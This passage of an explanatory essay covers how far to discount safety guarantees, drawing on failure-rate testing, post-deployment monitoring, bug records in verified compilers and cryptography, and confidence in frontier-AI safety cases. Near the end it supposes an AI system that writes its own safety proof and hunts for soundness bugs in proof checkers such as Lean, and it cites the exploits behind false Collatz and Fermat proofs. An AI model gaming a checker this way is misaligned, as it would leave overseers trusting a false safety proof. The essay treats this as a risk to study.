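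The company can also break a premise on purpose, in a simulator or on a closed course. It might calibrate the robot on dry roads and test it on wet ones, or partly cover its camera. These tests show how quickly failures increase as the premise becomes less accurate and which measurements change first, so the company knows what to monitor later.

### Monitoring after deployment

A successful test covers only the conditions in which it took place. To detect a later rise in the failure rate, the company can place the opposite bet, in which each failure multiplies the money by 5 and each clean trip multiplies it by about 0.96. The alarm sounds when the money reaches €20. If the true rate stays at or below 1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

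However, this bet is slower to detect a rise in the failure rate after a long clean record. If the rate jumps to 5%, a new gambler reaches €20 after about 70 trips on average, but one who has already lost money on 1,000 clean trips needs about 1,070.

To react faster, the company can split the €1 among gamblers, with a new one starting every 100 trips. Gambler number k gets a share of 1/(k(k+1)). The one who starts after 1,000 trips needs only about 190 trips to sound the alarm, and the limit on false alarms stays the same. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses similar restarts to monitor risk models.

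Monitoring also requires someone to determine whether each trial failed. Collisions are easy to notice, but a wrong answer from a health chatbot may not be. Checking a random sample of answers avoids the bias of relying on complaints. If the company checks some types of trip more often than others, it can weight the results by how common each type is in deployment. Li and colleagues prove that their bound remains valid with these weights if the proportions are known.

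### Checking each output

Sometimes a program can check every output before anyone uses it. A heuristic proposes an answer, an exact check accepts or rejects it, and a slower or more cautious method takes over after a rejection. The guarantee then depends on the check and the fallback, not on the heuristic.

*CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies this to optimisation problems such as packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. A trained model predicts which items the program can ignore. Suppose the program already has a packing worth 100. For each item, it calculates an upper limit on the value of any packing that includes that item, using a version of the problem that allows fractions of items. If the limit is 97, no best packing contains the item, and the program can safely delete it. If the limit is 103, the item stays, whatever the model predicted. When the program can't solve the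 reduced problem in time, it uses a standard algorithm with a proved limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

Li and Hai trained the model on problems in which an item's value had little or no connection to its weight, then tested it on problems in which the two were closely related. Without the check, the model missed the best packing in 97.9% of cases and lost up to 26.2% of the value. With the check, it lost no value in any of the 48 cases. A proof covers all cases; without it, 48 tests with no failures would support only a failure rate below about 6%.

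The check accepted only 3.8% of deletions on one type of problem and none on the other. The answers were still correct, but the model had become nearly useless. In another task, choosing the lowest-weight collection of sets that covers every element, the check accepted almost everything the model proposed. Without the check, up to 10 of 30 problems ended up with no valid solution. An operator who records how often the check rejects a proposal can therefore notice when the model stops being useful.

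A practical check exists when an error is detectable from the output itself and checking takes much less work than finding the answer. An engineer can test a solution to a set of equations by substituting it back in, and a small program can check a neural network verifier's proof. But nobody can tell from a conformal range alone whether it contains the true answer, or from a SafeOpt setting alone whether it is safe. Confirming that the filter passes every version of a prompt left after erasing tokens takes the full enumeration that RandEC avoids.

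The fallback must also be safe and ready in time. A robot halfway across a road, for example, can't always stop safely. A shield checks every action, but only against its own model.

### Failure rates too low to test

For very rare failures, the required number of trials is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. On average, such software fails once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

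Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve this. For six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding just the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years.

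Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t. To be much more confident, the observer needs other grounds, such as a proof they have good reason to trust. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real product.

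Requiring a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that it was not proposed as a fixed limit. Fast simulation has since raised it. For example, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 computers could run them in about three and a half days.

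With so many trials, the main doubt is about the test itself rather than the sample size. The simulator may not produce the situations that cause failures, or the program that checks the results may not detect failures when they occur. If the program misses one kind of failure, three billion passing results provide no evidence that it is rare.

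## How far to discount a guarantee

Even after careful tests, an engineer is seldom certain that a proof still applies. Suppose an engineer tunes a robot with SafeOpt and relies on the theorem's promise that at most 1% of tuning sessions will include an unsafe trial. The promise holds only if β = 2 is large enough for this robot, and the engineer is 90% confident that it is. If it isn't, the risk might be 28.6%, the share of unsafe runs on the worst function that Fiedler and colleagues tested. The overall risk is then

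0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 28.6% ≈ 3.8%.

This is almost four times the promised limit, even though the engineer has fairly little doubt about the proof.

### The discount formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general rule:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument holds) × P(argument holds) + P(failure | argument fails) × P(argument fails).

The argument for a guarantee holds if the theorem is correct, its premises are true, and the code runs the proved algorithm or departs from it only in ways the proof allows. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar split, into theory, model and calculations, and multiply the three probabilities. If an engineer is 99% confident in the theorem, 92% in the premises and 99% in the code, the product is about 90%.

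Some substitutions invalidate the original argument entirely. RandEC, for example, doesn't check every remainder of a prompt, so the full method's guarantee shouldn't be given a 90% probability of holding for RandEC. The calculation has to start from RandEC's own proved floor of 30% and discount that for doubts about the premises behind it.

The formula also shows where more work would help. Tightening the promise from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the overall risk only from 3.8% to 2.9%, while raising confidence in the argument from 90% to 99% would reduce it to 1.3%. Using the average failure rate of 4% instead of the worst function's rate would also reduce it to 1.3%, but the engineer could justify that only with reason to think the robot is typical.

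When a guarantee promises a very small failure rate, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

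A more extreme example comes from the debate over whether particle colliders could create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind that figure, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster given a flaw, this would add a risk of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

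Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk, as Ord and colleagues accept for ordinary risks. A conformal range may be allowed to miss the truth 10% of the time, but if exchangeability fails, the actual rate could be 5% or 50%. When an argument puts the rate close to zero, however, almost any other rate is higher, so doubt raises the estimate.

### Partial belief and a clean record

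The hardest number to choose is the failure rate if the argument fails. Researchers in software reliability avoid choosing it by assuming the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who has a doubt of x that a system's failure rate is at most y. Without further evidence, the expert can claim only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most

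x + y − xy.

This is the discount formula, assuming the system always fails if the claim is false. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses can claim only that the chance of failure per use is at most 1.05%, which is 21 times the original figure. To claim at most one failure in 1,000 uses, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure that the rate is at most one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the result too conservative to be useful on its own.

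A short record of success makes a large difference. After 50 uses without a failure, the same expert can claim 0.057%, close to the original 0.05%. The record rules out the worst case, a system that always fails, because it would have failed on the first use. The most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about once in 50 uses, since one that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed much less often would add little risk.

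The same calculation applies to the SafeOpt engineer, whose 90% confidence in a 1% limit gives a bound of 10.9% before any sessions and about 1.1% after 50 safe ones. More safe sessions can't bring the bound below 1%, because the engineer has expressed no belief about lower rates.

Some proofs promise no failures at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show what partial belief in such a proof can support. Suppose an engineer is 50% confident that a car's control software has no dangerous faults, and a fleet has used it for a year without a failure. If the software is faulty, let u be its chance of getting through a year without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a second year without failures is

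(0.5 + 0.5u²) / (0.5 + 0.5u).

If an engineer is initially 50% confident that a system has no faults, and it runs for a year without failing, the engineer can claim at least an 83% chance that it will survive a second year, without knowing how bad any faults might be. The chance is lowest when u, a faulty system's probability of surviving a year, is about 0.41. A more reliable faulty system would do better in the second year, while a less reliable one would probably have failed in the first. With 90% initial confidence, the minimum is 97%. Over a very long future, these minimums fall back to the initial 50% and 90%.

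A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, since people normally withdraw such a product after a failure until someone finds the cause.

The number of clean uses needed depends heavily on the initial belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many would give 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will also succeed. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely needs 4,602. An assessor who specifies only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs between 39,000 and 47,000. Both start with almost no confidence that the system is very reliable. The SafeOpt engineer needed only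 50 sessions because most of the assurance came from the initial 90%.

A weaker claim can also be easier to support. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could take over if the software failed. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

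### Where the probabilities come from

Error rates in published research provide a rough starting point for the discount. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The share with serious flaws is probably higher, because many flaws never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

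Formally verified software is a closer comparison, because it also combines a proof with code that must run in the real world. CompCert, the best-studied example, is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs after three years of random tests, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. But they spent about six years of processor time testing the latest development version of CompCert and found no wrong code, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

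CompCert has had bugs that could produce wrong code without warning, despite its proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that, for example, the formal description of the programming language or the processor may be wrong, or unverified code may behave differently from what the proof assumes. The proof checker, Coq, has also had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that developers would exploit such a bug by accident and also miss the resulting error in tests.

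Verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent, have had more problems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three research prototypes:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated message overwrites newer data |
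| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification allows a request to take effect twice |

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found elsewhere.

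A similar pattern appears in newer software. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, and both bugs they exposed were outside what the proofs covered.

Specifications are a weaker point than these results suggest. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports specification bugs in a verified library from Amazon, some of them years old. In some cases, the program could never reach the statement the verifier was supposed to check. A requirement that applies only when a number is both below 5 and above 10, for example, always passes because no such number exists.

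Researchers disagree about how often verified cryptography contains errors. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a library with 245,000 lines of verified code. The developers twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026; last revised in June) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof.

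None of these studies gives a probability that a particular guarantee applies. They counted bugs, and many of those bugs would never violate the property that a user cares about. But they suggest that an engineer should doubt the premises, specifications and connecting code much more than the theorem. Error counts for neural network verifiers, such as those from VNN-COMP, are even harder to convert into probabilities, because the organisers can't detect every false proof.

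Tests of the approximated method can estimate the other unknown, the failure rate if the argument fails. The 28.6% for SafeOpt came from such a test, but it used artificial functions that may not resemble the engineer's robot. Testing could also show whether people's confidence in proofs is justified. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experiment on whether assessors' confidence that software has no faults predicts how long it runs without failing.

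### Are the numbers invented?

An obvious objection is that the engineer made up the 90%, and there is good reason to distrust such judgements. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people estimate probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Software experts see few comparable systems and rarely learn their true failure rates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people often have to decide before good statistics exist, and that doing nothing is also a choice. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before the disaster had no large statistical trials to rely on. Ignoring doubt about an argument also amounts to choosing a number, 100% certainty.

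An engineer can use ranges to avoid false precision. For example, the failure rate might be 1% if the safety argument holds and between 5% and 50% if it doesn't. If confidence in the argument is between 80% and 99%, the overall risk is then between 1.0% and 10.8%. Even this wide range can be enough to make a decision. An engineer who can tolerate a 15% risk can go ahead, while one who needs a risk below 1% can't rely on the guarantee.

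*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking language models to play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and several copies of a model may all make the same mistake.

### Failures with shared causes

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce doubt. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if they share a premise that might be wrong, the chance could be as high as 10%. A shield built from a simulator and then tested in the same simulator has this problem, because an error in the simulator could affect both the proof and the test.

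Separately written proof checkers can share a weakness. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a deliberately false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, published in July 2026, that exploited a flaw in the core program Lean uses to check proofs. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it. Lean's developers had a fix available within a day of learning about the flaw.

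An engineer can avoid assuming that the steps of an argument fail independently by adding their chances of being wrong instead of multiplying their chances of being right. If an argument needs seven steps and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed 4.9%, even if the errors are correlated. When two arguments support the same claim, the safe assumption is that whenever the stronger one is wrong, the other is wrong too.

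A shared cause can also do more harm by making many failures happen together. Suppose a company uses SafeOpt with β = 2 to tune 1,000 identical robots. The average risk of 3.8% implies about 38 unsafe sessions. But β is either large enough for all the robots or too small for all of them. The company therefore has a 90% chance of at most about 10 unsafe sessions and a 10% chance of about 286, which it may not survive even if it could cope with 38.

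Conservative Bayesian methods can fail in a similar way, because the versions above assume independent uses. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### Can a void proof still improve a system?

Work on a proof may make a system safer even if the proof turns out not to apply, because developers have to state precisely what the system should do and often find errors along the way. The three verified distributed systems are some evidence for this. All three had bugs that broke their guarantees or caused other serious failures, but their protocols were much more reliable than those of unverified systems.

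The discount formula can account for this with a lower failure rate for cases where the argument fails. If evidence showed that the SafeOpt engineer's method would fail 5% of the time in those cases instead of 28.6%, the overall risk would fall from 3.8% to 1.4%. That evidence has to come from tests or experience with similar systems, not from a theorem about the exact method. Using the same theorem to justify both high confidence in the argument and a low failure rate when the argument fails would count it twice.

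The benefit also depends on which part of the method the engineers changed. GreedyEC, for example, has no proven floor, but it keeps the full method's useful idea of looking for a harmful request inside a longer prompt.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

These questions matter most for proposals to require proofs of safety for advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. They would require developers of AI above some level of risk or capability to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety. They also consider it plausible that AI with safety guarantees could remain competitive with AI that has none.

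This approach is strong because it makes assumptions explicit. An outside expert can examine a written model of how a system affects the world, look for missing hazards and ask for a better version. A long series of successful tests gives the expert much less to examine. Verified software also shows that proofs can remove whole classes of errors from complicated programs.

One objection is that the most important premises may still be wrong after every inspection. CompCert's proof depends on accurate descriptions of a programming language and a processor, both of which people designed and documented. A proof that an AI system won't cause serious harm might need a model of human behaviour, the economy or biology. Nobody can describe these as exactly, and the harm that the specification leaves out may be the one that occurs. Verified systems have failed where they connect to networks and disks,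 which are far easier to describe.

Advocates expect inspection to raise the probability that the argument holds, while sceptics doubt that it can rise high enough to justify a promise of very small risk. The evidence so far supports the advocates on well-defined components, such as a proof checker or the part of a program that controls access to a machine. It gives much less support to guarantees about how a general-purpose AI system will affect society. A modest guarantee could still be valuable there, particularly if the alternative is testing alone, which can't establish very low failure rates either.

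The good record of proof checkers may also be less reassuring when capable AI writes the proofs. Bugs in Coq mattered little when nobody was trying to exploit them, but an AI system that writes its own safety proof might search for them. After the false Collatz proof, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said that AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that another bug let Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers fixed both bugs, and each fix makes the checker more reliable. But someone who receives a proof from an untrusted system should still doubt the checker more than someone who wrote the proof in good faith.

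### Stating confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues studied how developers of the most advanced AI models could state their confidence in such an argument. Their example was a claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that assigns a probability to each part of the argument and combines these into an overall figure.

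In a small part of the case with only seven components, 95% overall confidence required 99.3% confidence in each. Such figures would probably be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events. If a full case had 70 independent components and the argument needed all of them, 99.3% confidence in each would give only 61% overall. Several different arguments for the same claim could raise the figure.

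Barrett and colleagues also distinguish confidence in an argument from a probability stated in the claim. A developer could claim with low confidence that a system poses no risk, or with higher confidence that the risk is below 1%. A decision-maker therefore needs to know both the limit, such as "at most 1% of sessions are unsafe", and how confident the developer is in it, such as 90%.

Established standards often don't specify how much confidence a safety claim needs. Bishop and colleagues observed in 2011 that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, set target failure rates without specifying how confident anyone had to be that a system met them. A British defence standard from 2007 did discuss confidence, but only as high, medium or low. Britain's nuclear safety principles required independent checks of the software and its tests. An advisory group had discussed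 going further and requiring confidence to be as high as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted the idea.

In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how frontier AI developers should assess confidence. The car and aircraft industries have standards (ISO 26262 and DO-178C, respectively) that specify how much safety work each level of risk requires, but AI developers had to decide for themselves when they had done enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend common guidelines and outside reviewers explicitly tasked with finding flaws in the argument. They also suggest ranking doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would reduce overall confidence and how much work it would take to resolve.
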